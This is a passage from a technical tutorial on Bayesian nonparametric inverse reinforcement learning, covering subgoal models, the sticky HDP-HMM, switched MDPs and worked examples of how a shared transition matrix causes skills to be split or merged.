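The softmax slightly favours nearby subgoals. Stepping right from square 2 has probability 0.870 if the subgoal is square 3, 0.847 if it is square 4 and 0.823 if it is square 5, although right is the correct move in all three cases. This happens because discounting shrinks the difference in value between good and bad actions when the goal is far away. Šošić and colleagues argue that the preference for nearby subgoals is unjustified, since a recording may have stopped before the agent reached its goal. They rescale the Q values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst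 0. In the corridor, all three subgoals would then give the step the same probability.

### Planning once per visited state

Computing Q usually takes the most computation in IRL, because it means solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. Many methods solve a new one every time they adjust their estimate of the reward. Michini and How restrict the candidate subgoals to states that appear in the demonstrations. This assumes that the demonstrator eventually reached every subgoal, though not necessarily by the best route. Their method can then solve the planning problem for each candidate once, before sampling starts, and look up the results afterwards. With 75 recorded steps in a world of a million states, it needs at most 75 solutions, however long the sampler runs.

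Michini and How timed this method on a grid of 400 squares, with five demonstrations of 15 steps each. They compared it with three single-reward methods: Bayesian IRL, maximum margin planning, and a method by Abbeel and Ng that matches feature totals. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, added the totals.

| Method | Iterations needed | Preparation (seconds) | Each iteration (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
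|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | 10 | 15.3 | 0.21 | 17.4 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 10 | 0.42 | 1.65 | 16.9 |
| Maximum margin planning | 20 | 0.41 | 1.16 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian IRL | 105 | 0.56 | 3.27 | 344 |

Michini chose this example so that the subgoal method and Abbeel and Ng's would take about the same time overall, so the totals don't show which is faster in general. The first two columns of times are more useful to compare. The subgoal method does almost all its computation in advance, and the amount depends on the number of distinct states visited. It should do well when the demonstrations are short and contain many subgoals, and badly when there are a lot of data and only one goal. The method also reduces only the number of planning problems, not their size. Each one still covers the whole state space, and in Michini's later tests the method became extremely slow beyond about a thousand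 states if it solved every planning problem in full.

### Why a round trip defeats a single reward

On its round trip, the mouse leaves squares 2, 3 and 4 once in each direction, so the best single policy gives the trip a probability of only 1/64. A model with two subgoals could predict every step.

A loop that never crosses itself avoids this conflict. But if the agent can stand still and its moves always succeed, a reward that depends only on the state can't make it strictly better to keep going round the loop than to stop. Staying for ever on the most rewarding square of the route earns at least as much as continuing. At best, all the squares on the loop are equally rewarding, and then the agent has no reason to keep going. Adding a record of the past to the state would help here too, as would cutting the recording into pieces first. The subgoal model requires neither, because it explains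 each step without reference to how the agent arrived there, and the same square can appear twice with different subgoals.

Michini and How tested the method on three tasks in 20-by-20 grids with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and its moves went in the chosen direction 70% of the time. They counted the recorded steps at which the best action under the learned rewards differed from the demonstrator's, and averaged this count over 25 runs.

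In the first task, the demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn. The error reached its minimum after about 40 iterations, and after 100 the most probable subgoals were the three correct squares. The assignment of some steps was still unsettled because they made sense for more than one subgoal.

The second task, also used for the timings above, had one reward function, a randomly weighted sum of distances to six squares. This suited the three single-reward methods and violated the subgoal model's assumptions, but the subgoal method still reached the same minimum error. All the methods reached that error within 20 iterations except Bayesian IRL, which took about 100.

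The third task had five demonstrations of a loop through four subgoals, the last of them the starting square. None of the single-reward methods converged, while the subgoal method did almost as well as before and found all four squares. The demonstrator followed exactly the kind of subgoals the model assumes, and the error covers only the recorded steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model can fit a loop, but it doesn't test the model's predictions outside those steps.

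### From grids to a quadrotor and a car

Michini, Cutler and How (2013), in *Scalable reward learning from demonstration*, changed the method to avoid full planning. Michini's thesis describes two ways. One plans only for states near the demonstrations and states reached in simulated journeys, which was roughly ten times faster on grids of more than a thousand states. The other compares each recorded action with the action a simple controller would take to reach the subgoal, so it needs neither planning nor a grid. In one test, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor through a manoeuvre by hand. The sampler took about three seconds to find four subgoals, one at each corner of the path, and a flying quadrotor used them as waypoints. When no suitable controller exists, a continuous version spreads each subgoal's reward over nearby states with a Gaussian process, a standard tool for fitting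 smooth functions. From 30 seconds of driving by a remote-controlled car, it found six subgoals, which correspond to stopping, going straight, turning left and right, and drifting left and right. Michini, Walsh and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning From Demonstration*, present the discrete and continuous versions as one framework.

The number of subgoals found in the car demonstrations depended on τ, the assumed reliability of the driver. Michini recorded right turns of three different radii and ran the sampler 50 times at each of a range of τ values. Below 10, it found one subgoal, because every difference between the turns could be explained as driver error. Between 10 and 60 it found about three, and above 60 it found more, because small wobbles then counted as intentional. The restaurant process removes the need to choose the number of clusters directly, but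 here the choice of τ still partly determined it.

### Reaching the flag through the swamp

A single target state can't express "reach the flag and avoid the swamp". Suppose the flag is four steps away through two squares of swamp, or six steps away on dry ground. With γ at 0.9, an agent whose only reward is 1 at the flag values the short route at 0.9³, or 0.73, and the dry route at 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so it goes through the swamp. A penalty of 0.1 for each swamp square would reduce the value of the short route to 0.56 and make the dry route better, but a subgoal reward can't include that penalty. Feature subgoals can't either, because they also give every other state a reward of zero.

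Šošić and colleagues reply that combinations of subgoals can reproduce equally complex behaviour, because the number of subgoals is unlimited. A few subgoals on dry ground would lead the agent round the swamp. In their experiments on randomly generated worlds, their subgoal method beat the alternatives even when the true reward was spread over many states. But if the swamp moves, subgoals placed around its old position will send the agent on a pointless detour, or into the swamp, because they record where the demonstrator went but not why. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints Using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the subgoals but adds constraints that apply only during part of a demonstration, such as keeping a robot's gripper aligned with an axis.

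### Steps in no particular order

Under the restaurant process, a grouping's probability depends on how many steps each subgoal has, not on their order. The correct grouping of the mouse's round trip, four steps to the water and then four to the nest, has a prior probability of 1/1,120. So does one that alternates between the two subgoals at every step. Under the mouse's skill transition matrix from earlier, four steps of each skill in succession are 1,728 times as probable as alternation, if both sequences start with seeking water.

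This makes it hard to tell a slip from a change of mind. Suppose a mouse heading home steps left once from square 3, then carries on to the nest. If the water and nest tables are equally large and we ignore the chance of a new table, the subgoal model gives an 85% chance that the mouse briefly wanted water. The transition matrix gives 30% if we are sure that the mouse was heading home just before and just after that step. The problem is less serious when the skills look very different. For the car, the steps of each manoeuvre mostly came out in unbroken stretches, although the prior did not encourage this.

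Prediction is affected more. To choose a subgoal in a new state, Michini and How propose adding up each table's probability over all possible actions and taking the table with the highest total. But Šošić and colleagues point out that the action probabilities add up to 1 under every subgoal, so the state has no effect on the choice. The choice depends only on the restaurant rule, which favours the largest table wherever the agent is. Michini and How's alternative is to follow the subgoals in the order the demonstrator reached them. This works for a single loop but not for several recordings that visit the subgoals in different orders, so it wouldn't help our cook with twelve dishes.

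Šošić and colleagues partly fix this by changing the restaurant rule. In their version for goals that change over time, each step links to itself or to another step, and links between steps closer together in time are more probable. Steps joined by a chain of links share a subgoal. On the three-subgoal data from 2012, this produced smoother segments than the original method. If the probability of a link never falls to zero, steps far apart can still share a subgoal, so a skill can recur. But the links depend only on how much time separates two steps, so the model can make it likely that a cook keeps cracking eggs for several steps, but it can't represent that stirring usually comes next.

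## Switching between reward functions with an unknown number of skills: the HDP-HMM

A skill transition matrix can record that stirring usually follows cracking eggs. But an ordinary hidden Markov model (HMM) needs a matrix of fixed size, so the user has to know the number of skills in advance. Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen (2002), in *The Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, removed that requirement by letting the number of hidden states grow with the data. Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, turned the idea into a full probability model, the HDP-HMM. Surana and Srivastava (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*, applied a version of it to IRL, giving each hidden state its own reward function.

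### Why separate rows share no skills

Each row of the matrix is a mixture that gives the probability of each skill coming next. The obvious way to allow unlimited skills is to give each row its own Dirichlet process. In the restaurant analogy, each current skill has its own restaurant, where the customers are the moves out of that skill and the tables are the skills they lead to.

This fails because each new table draws its reward function from a base distribution H, and two such draws have zero probability of being exactly equal. The row for seeking water might lead to a skill that values the nest at 0.913, and another row to one that values it at 0.908. A mouse would behave almost identically under both, but the model has to learn two rewards from two separate sets of steps.

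The mouse couldn't even keep seeking water for a second step, because that requires the water row to include the water skill itself, and an independent draw from H never includes it. Every step would start a new skill, the uninformative solution that Ranchod warned of.

We could give every row the same distribution, but then the next skill wouldn't depend on the current one, just as the order of the steps made no difference with Michini and How's subgoals. We could instead restrict H to a fixed list, such as the states in the recordings, which is where Michini and How's subgoals come from. Two rows could then contain the same subgoal by chance, but being common in one row wouldn't make it more likely in another. Teh and colleagues consider a fixed list too restrictive as a general solution.

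### Breaking one stick for all the rows

Their own solution is to draw the list of skills once, for all rows, and let the rows differ in how often they use each skill. This is the hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP):

β ~ GEM(γ)

Mⱼ ~ DP(αβ) for each skill j

Rₖ ~ H for each skill k

The sign ~ means "drawn from". β is a list of global weights, one for each skill, which add up to 1. Mⱼ is row j of the skill transition matrix (most papers write πⱼ, but π already stands for a policy here), and Rₖ is the reward function of skill k. α and γ are concentration parameters. This γ is not the discount factor, although papers use the same letter for both.

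GEM, named after Griffiths, Engen and McCloskey, is a recipe for breaking a stick. We start with a stick of length 1, break off a random fraction v₁ and call its length β₁. We then break off a fraction v₂ of what is left, and so on:

βₖ = vₖ Π (1 − vₗ)

where the product runs over all the earlier breaks l. Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, γ) distribution. At γ = 1, the break is equally likely to fall anywhere along the remaining stick. Suppose there are also seeds on square 3 of the corridor, and the first three breaks go like this:

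| Skill | Stick left before the break | Fraction broken off | Global weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek water | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to nest | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Look for seeds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All other skills | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |

The breaking never ends, so another skill can always be added, but the early breaks use up most of the stick. On average, 0.1% of the stick is left after ten breaks when γ = 1. When γ = 4, the average break takes a fifth of what remains, and 11% is left after ten. A larger γ therefore means more skills in regular use.

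Each row is then a random variation on β. If we lump the rare skills together, as in the table, the row follows a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αβ, which for α = 4 are 2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. On average the row equals β, and a larger α keeps it closer to β. For example, the entry for seeking water has a mean of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.22 at α = 4 and 0.05 at α = 99.

### A chain of restaurants with one menu

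Teh and colleagues also describe the HDP as a Chinese restaurant franchise. Each current skill still has its own restaurant, but all the restaurants have the same menu, and each dish on it is a skill with its reward function. Customers choose tables by the usual rule, with concentration parameter α. A new table now gets an existing dish with probability proportional to the number of tables serving it across the whole franchise, or a new dish with probability proportional to γ.

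Suppose we have seen nine moves out of "seek water", seven back to seeking water and two to the nest, and that the seven customers share one table and the two share another. Across the franchise, three tables serve water, two serve the nest and two serve seeds. With α and γ both at 1, the next customer opens a new table with probability 1/10, and a new table serves seeds with probability 2/8. A mouse that is seeking water will therefore seek seeds next with probability 2.5%, although we have never seen that move. The probability that it switches to a skill that is new everywhere is 1.25%. With separate restaurants, seeking seeds would have probability zero, and the whole 10% would go to skills never seen anywhere.

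The common menu of states helps with prediction too. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, tested it on simulated data with nine hidden states. One was a hub from which all the others were equally likely, and the rest mostly led back to the hub. They compared the HDP with a 50-state model with an independent prior on each row. Its rows could all reach the same 50 states, but a state that was popular in one row was no more likely to be popular in another. The HDP consistently inferred fewer states and predicted new sequences better. Fox and colleagues add that independent rows can do just as well when the observations identify the states clearly, or when the rows don't favour the same few states.

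Leaving the number of states open also improves prediction. Teh and colleagues trained an HDP-HMM on only 20 sentences from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to predict the next letter. On 40 other sentences, it did better than HMMs fitted in each of three standard ways, which they tried with every number of states from 1 to 60.

### Making skills last

The HDP does not account for the fact that skills usually last more than one step. All the rows have the same average, β, so staying with a skill is on average no more probable than switching to it from another. With the weights above, a mouse heading for its nest keeps going with an average probability of 0.3, and a thirsty mouse turns towards the nest with the same average probability.

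In the first example of skill switching, the mouse kept seeking water with probability 0.75 and kept heading home with probability 0.80. Reversing each row of that matrix gives a mouse that keeps seeking water with probability 0.25 and keeps heading home with probability 0.20, so it changes goals on most steps. If these are the only two skills and their global weights are equal, the HDP gives both matrices the same prior density, whatever the value of α. A small α makes each row favour a single skill, but that skill need not be the one the mouse is already using.

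Data does not always rule out rapid switching. Fox and colleagues simulated an HMM with five hidden states, each of which continued with probability 0.98 and produced one of 20 symbols at each step. After 30,000 rounds of sampling, the plain HDP-HMM still gave substantial probability to rapidly switching sequences. The model could fit the data by assigning different symbols to different states and jumping between them, and once the sampler had started to alternate, the restaurant rule reinforced the pattern. The extra states also worsened its predictions of new sequences. Actions, like these symbols, have no natural measure of similarity, so an IRL version probably has some of the same weakness. The reward function reduces the problem, because it links the actions an agent should take on different squares.

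The remedy is to add an extra amount κ to each row's own skill:

Mⱼ ~ DP(αβ + κδⱼ)

where δⱼ puts all its weight on skill j. The expected probability of moving from skill j to skill k becomes

(αβₖ + κ) / (α + κ) if k = j

αβₖ / (α + κ) otherwise

Fox and colleagues call this the sticky HDP-HMM. Setting κ to zero gives back the plain version. With the same β, α = 4 and κ = 6, the expected rows are:

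| Current skill | Next: seek water | Next: go to nest | Next: look for seeds | Next: any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek water | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Go to nest | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Look for seeds | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

A mouse with these probabilities would seek water for an average of five steps at a time, compared with two under the plain β. When it does switch, it is still more likely to switch to a popular skill. With two equally popular skills, the persistent matrix now has 12^κ times the prior density of the reversed one, which is 12 times at κ = 1 and about three million times at κ = 6.

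Fox and colleagues infer κ along with everything else, so the user doesn't have to choose it. They do this through the ratio ρ = κ/(α + κ), which is 0.6 in the table. Their prior for ρ strongly favours persistence, with a mean of 0.91, but the data can outweigh it. When they simulated states that continued with a probability of only 0.4, the inferred ρ was close to that value. The sticky model found the right states as quickly as the plain one, although its results varied more from run to run.

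A single κ also gives every skill the same extra bias towards continuing. Fox and colleagues, who were dividing recordings of meetings by speaker, assumed that different people speak for similar lengths of time. That assumption is less plausible for cracking an egg and kneading dough, although the rows can still come to differ as data accumulates. HMMs in general are also limited because, for any fixed probability of continuing, the most probable run length is one step, and longer runs are steadily less probable. This fitted the speakers reasonably well, but it doesn't suit a mouse going to the water from square 4, which needs at least three steps.

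The sticky HDP-HMM is still in use. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) uses it to follow emotional states from one utterance to the next, again because it infers the number of states and discourages constant switching.

### A reward function for every hidden state

Surana and Srivastava applied the sticky prior to what they call a switched Markov decision process, in which an agent switches over time between simpler behaviours, each represented by an ordinary MDP. *Vision-Based Autonomous Sensor-Tasking in Uncertain Adversarial Environments* (Surana and Tannenbaum, 2015) describes the wider project on recognising and predicting what people do in surveillance video. The project began with Markov models of movement that contained no goals. These could detect unusual behaviour, such as someone lingering near the tables in a cafeteria, but they were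 not effective at forecasting because over long periods they turn into a random walk. A reward function gives the modelled agent a goal, and using several allows that goal to change over time.

With the softmax likelihood from earlier, we can write such a model as follows. First draw β, the rows of M and the reward functions, using the sticky prior. Then, at each step t of each demonstration:

aₜ ~ the softmax policy for the reward function of skill zₜ

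sₜ₊₁ ~ T(s′|sₜ,aₜ)

zₜ₊₁ ~ row zₜ of M

The Q values for each skill come from that skill's own MDP, so the agent plans as if it would never switch. For example, a mouse on its way to drink ignores the journey home afterwards, even if a slightly different route would shorten it. This assumption lets us solve one ordinary planning problem per skill.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* explains why the sticky prior suits IRL. It argues that earlier Dirichlet process models often create redundant states and switch rapidly among them, which makes the results hard to interpret. It credits Surana and Srivastava with addressing this.

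### One cycle of the sampler

Surana and Srivastava use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample from the posterior. A natural way to do this for such a model is to adapt the sampler that Fox and colleagues designed for the sticky HDP-HMM, replacing their observation parameters with reward functions. The sampler caps the number of skills at some L well above the number expected (Fox and colleagues used 20 for simulations with three to five states). This replaces the infinite stick with a finite Dirichlet distribution, and the approximation becomes exact as L grows. Each round redraws the skill sequences, the transition rows and the rewards.

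**The skill sequences.** Holding M and the rewards fixed, the sampler redraws the whole sequence of skills for each demonstration. It first works backwards through the recording to compute how probable the later actions are, given each possible skill at each step:

bₜ(k) = Σ M(k,j) P(aₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁,j) bₜ₊₁(j)

where the sum runs over skills j, and b is 1 at the last step. It then moves forwards and draws one skill at a time. The probability of drawing skill k at step t + 1, after skill j at step t, is proportional to

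M(j,k) P(aₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁,k) bₜ₊₁(k)

Take the mouse that changed its mind on square 2, whose first two steps EM treated as errors. Now allow switching, with the original matrix (0.75 and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.80), τ = 10, rewards of 1 and equal chances for the first skill. These are the probabilities of drawing the correct skill at each step, given that all the earlier draws were correct:

| Step | Correct skill | Probability of drawing it |
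|---|---|---|
| Left from square 4 | Seek water | 90% |
| Left from square 3 | Seek water | 86% |
| Right from square 2 | Go to nest | 85% |
| Right from square 3 | Go to nest | 98% |
| Right from square 4 | Go to nest | 95% |

Multiplying them gives 61%, so the sampler draws the entire correct sequence in about three rounds out of five. It assigns all five steps to the nest in only 6% of rounds. The remaining rounds mostly put the change of mind at the wrong step or add a switch that didn't happen.

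Drawing the whole state sequence at once is important for reuse. Fox and colleagues also tried a sampler that changes one assignment at a time. With the sticky prior, it sometimes gave two separate stretches of the same state different labels, and then had trouble merging them. Merging would mean relabelling one stretch step by step, and each partial relabelling splits a run, which the prior makes unlikely. In a recording of a cook, cracking eggs at the start and cracking eggs near the end would then become two skills. The joint draw avoids this problem, but its computation grows with the length of the recording times L².

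**The transition rows.** Next, the sampler holds the skill sequences fixed and counts how often each skill followed each other skill across all the demonstrations. It adds these counts to the prior's parameters and draws each row from the resulting Dirichlet distribution. Suppose the sampler has drawn the correct sequence for the mouse that changed its mind. That recording contains one move from water to water and one from water to nest. A second recording, of a mouse that seeks water for four steps, adds three more moves from water to water. The water row's prior parameters, from the sticky table, were 8, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The counts raise these to 12, 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the average probability of continuing to seek water stays at 80%, and that of turning for the nest rises from 12% to 15%.

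The sampler also redraws β, using counts of tables in the franchise instead of customers and leaving out tables that exist only because of the sticky term. Otherwise, a skill that lasted a long time would look like a popular destination for every other skill. Finally, the sampler redraws α + κ, ρ and γ.

**The rewards.** Once the skill sequences are fixed, each skill has its own set of steps, which can come from any part of any demonstration, as in the subgoal model. The sampler then learns each skill's reward by ordinary Bayesian IRL on those steps, for example with the gradient-guided proposal that Choi and Kim used for each of their clusters. It doesn't need the matrix M here, because the skill at each step is already known. If a skill has no steps, the sampler draws its reward from H so that the skill is available as a candidate in the next round.

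### A simulated city

Surana and Tannenbaum test the switched model in a simulated city. The map is a grid with buildings in some cells, and an agent can move north, south, east or west. Its reward is a weighted sum of four functions. One penalises cells with buildings, and each of the others is high near one of three destinations, A, B and C. The agent has three simple behaviours, each of which is to head for one of the destinations. In the switching test, it switched between all three behaviours, but once it was heading for B, it was very likely to continue.

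Surana and Tannenbaum ran the sampler for 5,000 rounds on unlabelled recordings of this switching behaviour. In the run they show, the sampled reward weights formed three clusters, which matched the three destinations. They also measured the Hamming distance, which is the share of steps where the model assigns the wrong skill, under the best matching of inferred skills to true ones. This distance fell to low values when averaged over several runs.

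For comparison, they fitted a single reward function to the same recordings with Bayesian IRL. The samples were scattered randomly over the possible weights, because no weights explained the recordings well and the sampler got stuck where most moves were about equally bad. The recordings were also much less probable under the single reward than under the switched model, and more sampling didn't help much.

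The switched model also did better at prediction. As the researchers revealed more of a new agent's path, the model identified the switching behaviour early and predicted the rest of the path accurately. With models learned by single-reward IRL, the classification kept changing between behaviours, and the predicted path changed with it.

These results support the claim that an agent with several goals needs several rewards. They are weaker evidence for the HDP, since the only competitor had a single reward. An HMM with the number of skills fixed at three might have done just as well, and so might a plain HDP-HMM without the sticky term. The results also don't show how well the model handles skills that are harder to tell apart than three trips to different places. A single transition matrix was the right choice for these recordings because they all came from one kind of switching agent.

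### Sharing between rows and sharing between demonstrations

When we apply an HDP-HMM to many demonstrations in this way, only a few things are specific to each one:

| Quantity | Separate for each demonstration? |
|---|---|
| Recorded states and actions | Yes |
| Skill sequence z | Yes |
| Reward function of each skill | No |
| Skill transition matrix M | No |
| Global weights β, and α, κ and γ | No |
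| Environment dynamics T | No |

Each cook has a separate skill sequence, so two cooks can perform the same skills in a different order or at different times. But both sequences come from the same transition matrix. In the model, if stirring follows egg-cracking with 90% probability for one cook, it does so with the same probability for the other.

In the HDP-HMM, the groups that share skills are the rows of the transition matrix. The HDP ensures that a mouse can reach the same nest skill from seeking water and from looking for seeds. It doesn't determine how one demonstration relates to another, and we could apply it to a single recording. The word "hierarchical", or the statement that the HDP shares skills between groups, can wrongly suggest that the groups are demonstrations. That reading would fit one of the examples that Teh and colleagues use to motivate the HDP, in which the groups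 are documents, the clusters are topics, and each document has its own mixture of topics from a common list. If demonstrations took the place of documents, each would have its own mixture of skills.

Teh and colleagues point out that a set of sequences can have another level in the hierarchy, where each sequence has its own HDP-HMM and a master Dirichlet process connects them. Fox and Jordan (2013), in *Mixed Membership Models for Time Series*, write out two ways of giving each demonstration d its own matrix. The simpler one draws every row of every matrix around the same global weights:

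M⁽ᵈ⁾ⱼ ~ DP(αβ)

All demonstrations then use the same skills, but they share information only about how common each skill is overall. Suppose stirring has a global weight of 0.3 but follows egg-cracking 90% of the time in a hundred recordings. For a new cook, this model would start with a 30% probability that stirring follows egg-cracking, because it treats each cook's transition probabilities as specific to that cook.

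The other version adds a typical row for each skill, and each demonstration's row varies around it:

M⁽⁰⁾ⱼ ~ DP(ηβ)

M⁽ᵈ⁾ⱼ ~ DP(αM⁽⁰⁾ⱼ)

where η is another concentration parameter. The model would now expect something near 90% for the new cook, but it could revise this for that cook alone if the recording showed otherwise. A single common matrix also predicts about 90%, but it can only revise the figure for everyone at once.

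As far as Fox and Jordan knew in 2013, nobody had discussed these versions before. They found that models of several time series typically relied on "exact sharing of the same transition matrix". Ranchod objects to using the HDP-HMM for skill discovery because demonstrations of different tasks are unlikely to have the same skills and transitions between them.

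## Why one transition matrix for all demonstrations discourages reused skills

People who bake cakes and people who fry eggs follow different routines, so a single skill transition matrix for both is clearly wrong. Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris argued in 2015 that giving every demonstration the same transition probabilities also discourages the reuse of skills for different goals. They made this criticism of Surana and Srivastava's model in their review of related work. If they are right, the assumption undermines one of the main reasons to look for skills. Ranchod's example of reuse is a basketball player who takes up soccer and doesn't have to learn to run again.

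*Markov Decision Process for MOOC users behavioral inference* (Jarboui, Gruson-Daniel and colleagues, 2019) applies a simpler version of Surana and Srivastava's model, with a fixed number of skills, to people taking online courses. Its sampler also adds up the moves between skills over all users before drawing the transition matrix, so the draw doesn't depend on which user made which move.

Jarboui and colleagues had already sorted the users into seven types. "Participants" do all the chapters and quizzes, "big starters" behave like participants for the first three chapters, and "late quitters" do so until the last three. Under a single matrix, everyone who is participating has the same chance of giving up at the next step. To represent these differences, the model would need several copies of the participating skill, identical except for how long they last.

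### One egg, two recipes

Copies of a skill also help the model when tasks differ in which skill comes next. The calculation below shows how the claim by Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris can be true and how much data it takes, though the calculation is not from their paper.

Suppose we record two tasks. In the first, a cook making cake batter alternates between stirring and cracking an egg. In the second, a cook fries eggs one at a time, cracking each new egg when the last one is done. We call cracking an egg skill A, stirring B and frying C. A is always followed by B in the first task and by C in the second. Each task has n moves out of A, and recordings of the first task start with B while those of the second start with C. To isolate the effect of the matrix, we assume that we know where each skill begins and ends, and we count only the moves between different skills.

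A model with a common matrix can explain these recordings in two ways. It can keep one egg-cracking skill, which stirring and frying each follow half the time. Or it can split that skill into two copies, A₁ and A₂, with the same reward function. Stirring then leads to A₁ and back to stirring, while frying leads to A₂ and back to frying, so each skill is followed by only one other. The second copy serves only to record which recipe the cook is following, which the Markov model has no other way to do. Sheng and colleagues noted in 2026 that recent methods still model switches with either a memoryless chain like this one or a fixed window of history.

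To compare the two explanations, give each row a uniform Dirichlet prior over its two candidate successors. This means that, before we see any data, every division of probability between them is equally likely. If n moves out of a skill all go to the same successor, their joint probability is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which comes to 1/(n + 1). If n go to each successor, it is n! n!/(2n + 1)!. So the probabilities of the moves are

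one skill A: n! n! / (2n + 1)!

two copies of A: 1 / (n + 1)⁴

The fourth power arises because there are now four rows to learn. Each copy of A has to settle on a successor, and stirring and frying each have to settle on a copy. The gain from duplication is the logarithm of the ratio:

gain = ln[(2n + 1)! / (n!)²] − 4 ln(n + 1)

The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

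But the second copy needs its own reward function. Suppose a reward has four weights and each visit to a skill lasts ten steps. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation, gives a penalty of (4/2) ln N for fitting four weights to N steps. If each copy covers n visits, the total penalty for two copies is 4 ln(10n), compared with 2 ln(20n) for one skill covering all 2n visits. The second copy therefore adds a penalty of 2 ln(5n). The best-fitting reward is the same either way, so the second copy doesn't improve the action predictions to offset this penalty.

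| Exits from A per task | Gain on transitions | Cost of second reward | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 6.4 | One skill |
| 10 | 5.6 | 7.8 | One skill |
| 13 | 8.9 | 8.3 | Two copies |
| 20 | 17.2 | 9.2 | Two copies |
| 50 | 55.7 | 11.0 | Two copies |

With ten exits per task, the model favours the single skill by about 9 to 1. With twenty, it favours two copies by about 2,900 to 1, although the cooks are doing what they did before. The extra data makes the model split a skill that it had correctly shared, whereas we usually expect more data to correct a bad assumption.

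### Why the gain outruns the cost

The blurred row gives each move a probability of about a half, however many moves we have already seen. Each move therefore lowers the log-likelihood by about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the total reduction grows in proportion to n. A sharp row soon gives the correct successor a probability close to 1, so later moves lower the log-likelihood very little.

The second reward function adds only four weights to estimate. The range of values that fits N steps narrows in proportion to 1/√N, so a smaller share of the prior fits as N grows, which gives a penalty of ½ ln N per weight. Doubling the exits per task from 20 to 40 adds about 25 nats to the gain and only 1.4 to the penalty.

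The model splits A later when the rewards are more complicated. With 40 weights instead of four, the split would take about 100 exits per task. If each reward is instead a single subgoal chosen from 400 equally likely states, as in Michini and How's approach, the penalty for a copy is ln 400, or 6.0 nats, however much data there is. A full HDP also adds a penalty for bringing another skill into use, but that penalty barely grows with the data. A richer reward function or a stricter prior can therefore postpone the split, but neither prevents it if the two tasks keep their separate routines.

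What does prevent it is letting each task have its own row for egg-cracking. There is then one A and one reward function, but A leads to stirring in the first task's matrix and to frying in the second's. The two rows cost ln(n + 1) each, and stirring and frying don't have to choose between copies. These are the full costs in nats, where lower is better:

| Model | Moves, n = 10 | Rewards for A, n = 10 | Total | Moves, n = 20 | Rewards for A, n = 20 | Total |
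|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A, common row | 15.2 | 10.6 | 26 | 29.4 | 12.0 | 41 |
| Two copies of A | 9.6 | 18.4 | 28 | 12.2 | 21.2 | 33 |
| One A, a row for each task | 4.8 | 10.6 | 15 | 6.1 | 12.0 | 18 |

Separate rows do better than both alternatives at every n. A model with a common matrix must either share the skill or predict what comes next, although the behaviour itself does not require that choice.

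### What a duplicate costs the user

A model with a duplicated skill can still predict the recordings very well, so a user who checks only predictions may not notice the duplication. But each copy's reward weights are estimated from half of the egg-cracking data, which makes their errors about 1.4 times as large. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Modeling of Multiple Related Time Series via the Beta Process*, point out that pooling data from several recordings improves the estimates of shared behaviours, especially when data is limited. Duplication loses that advantage, and if each of many recipes ends up with its own copy, we are almost back to clustering whole demonstrations, where the model could learn nothing about omelettes from a hundred cake demonstrations.

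The results also don't show that the two tasks have anything in common. The user sees one skill that occurs only in cakes and another that occurs only in fried eggs. Comparing their reward weights may not reveal the connection, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Comparing the policies would be safer, but the user would first have to suspect that the skills were the same.

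Duplicate skills also make it harder for a robot to plan with the library later. Ranchod warns that a large library can make it hard to select the useful skills, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. With four skills there are 1,024 possible sequences of five, and with eight there are 32,768. If half of the eight are copies, the extra sequences contain no new behaviour. A new recipe can add yet another copy. If the cook cracks an egg and then poaches it, neither existing copy of the cracking skill leads to poaching, so the model has to either spread one copy's transition probabilities over more next skills or make a third copy.

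### The opposite error

A common matrix can also make the model merge two different skills. Suppose we have long recordings of a cook who cracks an egg and then stirs, and who does this 80 times in all. In a shorter recording, a second cook cracks an egg and then whisks, and does this ten times. Whisking looks a lot like stirring but has a slightly different reward function. Each visit to a skill again lasts ten steps.

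If the model treats whisking as stirring, egg-cracking has only one successor and its row costs nothing. Recognising whisking as a separate skill has a price, which depends on how the matrix handles it:

| How the model keeps whisking separate | Moves | Extra rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common row that leads to both | 33.9 | 9.0 | 43 |
| A common matrix, with egg-cracking duplicated too | 13.6 | 18.0 | 32 |
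| A separate row for each cook | 6.8 | 9.0 | 16 |

To make up for this penalty, the whisking reward has to explain the hundred whisking steps better than the stirring reward does. With separate rows, it has to make each step about 1.2 times as probable on average. With a common matrix, the figure is about 1.4, even if the model duplicates egg-cracking, which is the option with the smaller penalty. If the true improvement lies between these figures, a model with separate rows finds the whisking skill, while a model with a common matrix merges it with stirring. Fox and colleagues saw this kind of merging in simulated data, when a short recording contained a behaviour similar to one that appeared in two longer recordings.

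So exact sharing can produce too many skills or too few. It tends to split a skill when the behaviour is the same but the next skill differs, and to merge skills when their behaviour differs slightly and one is much rarer. Both errors can occur in the same model, so the number of skills could be correct even though the skills are wrong. In the whisking example, a model that incurred the 32-nat penalty would have identified whisking correctly but wrongly split egg-cracking.

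### A matrix for every demonstration

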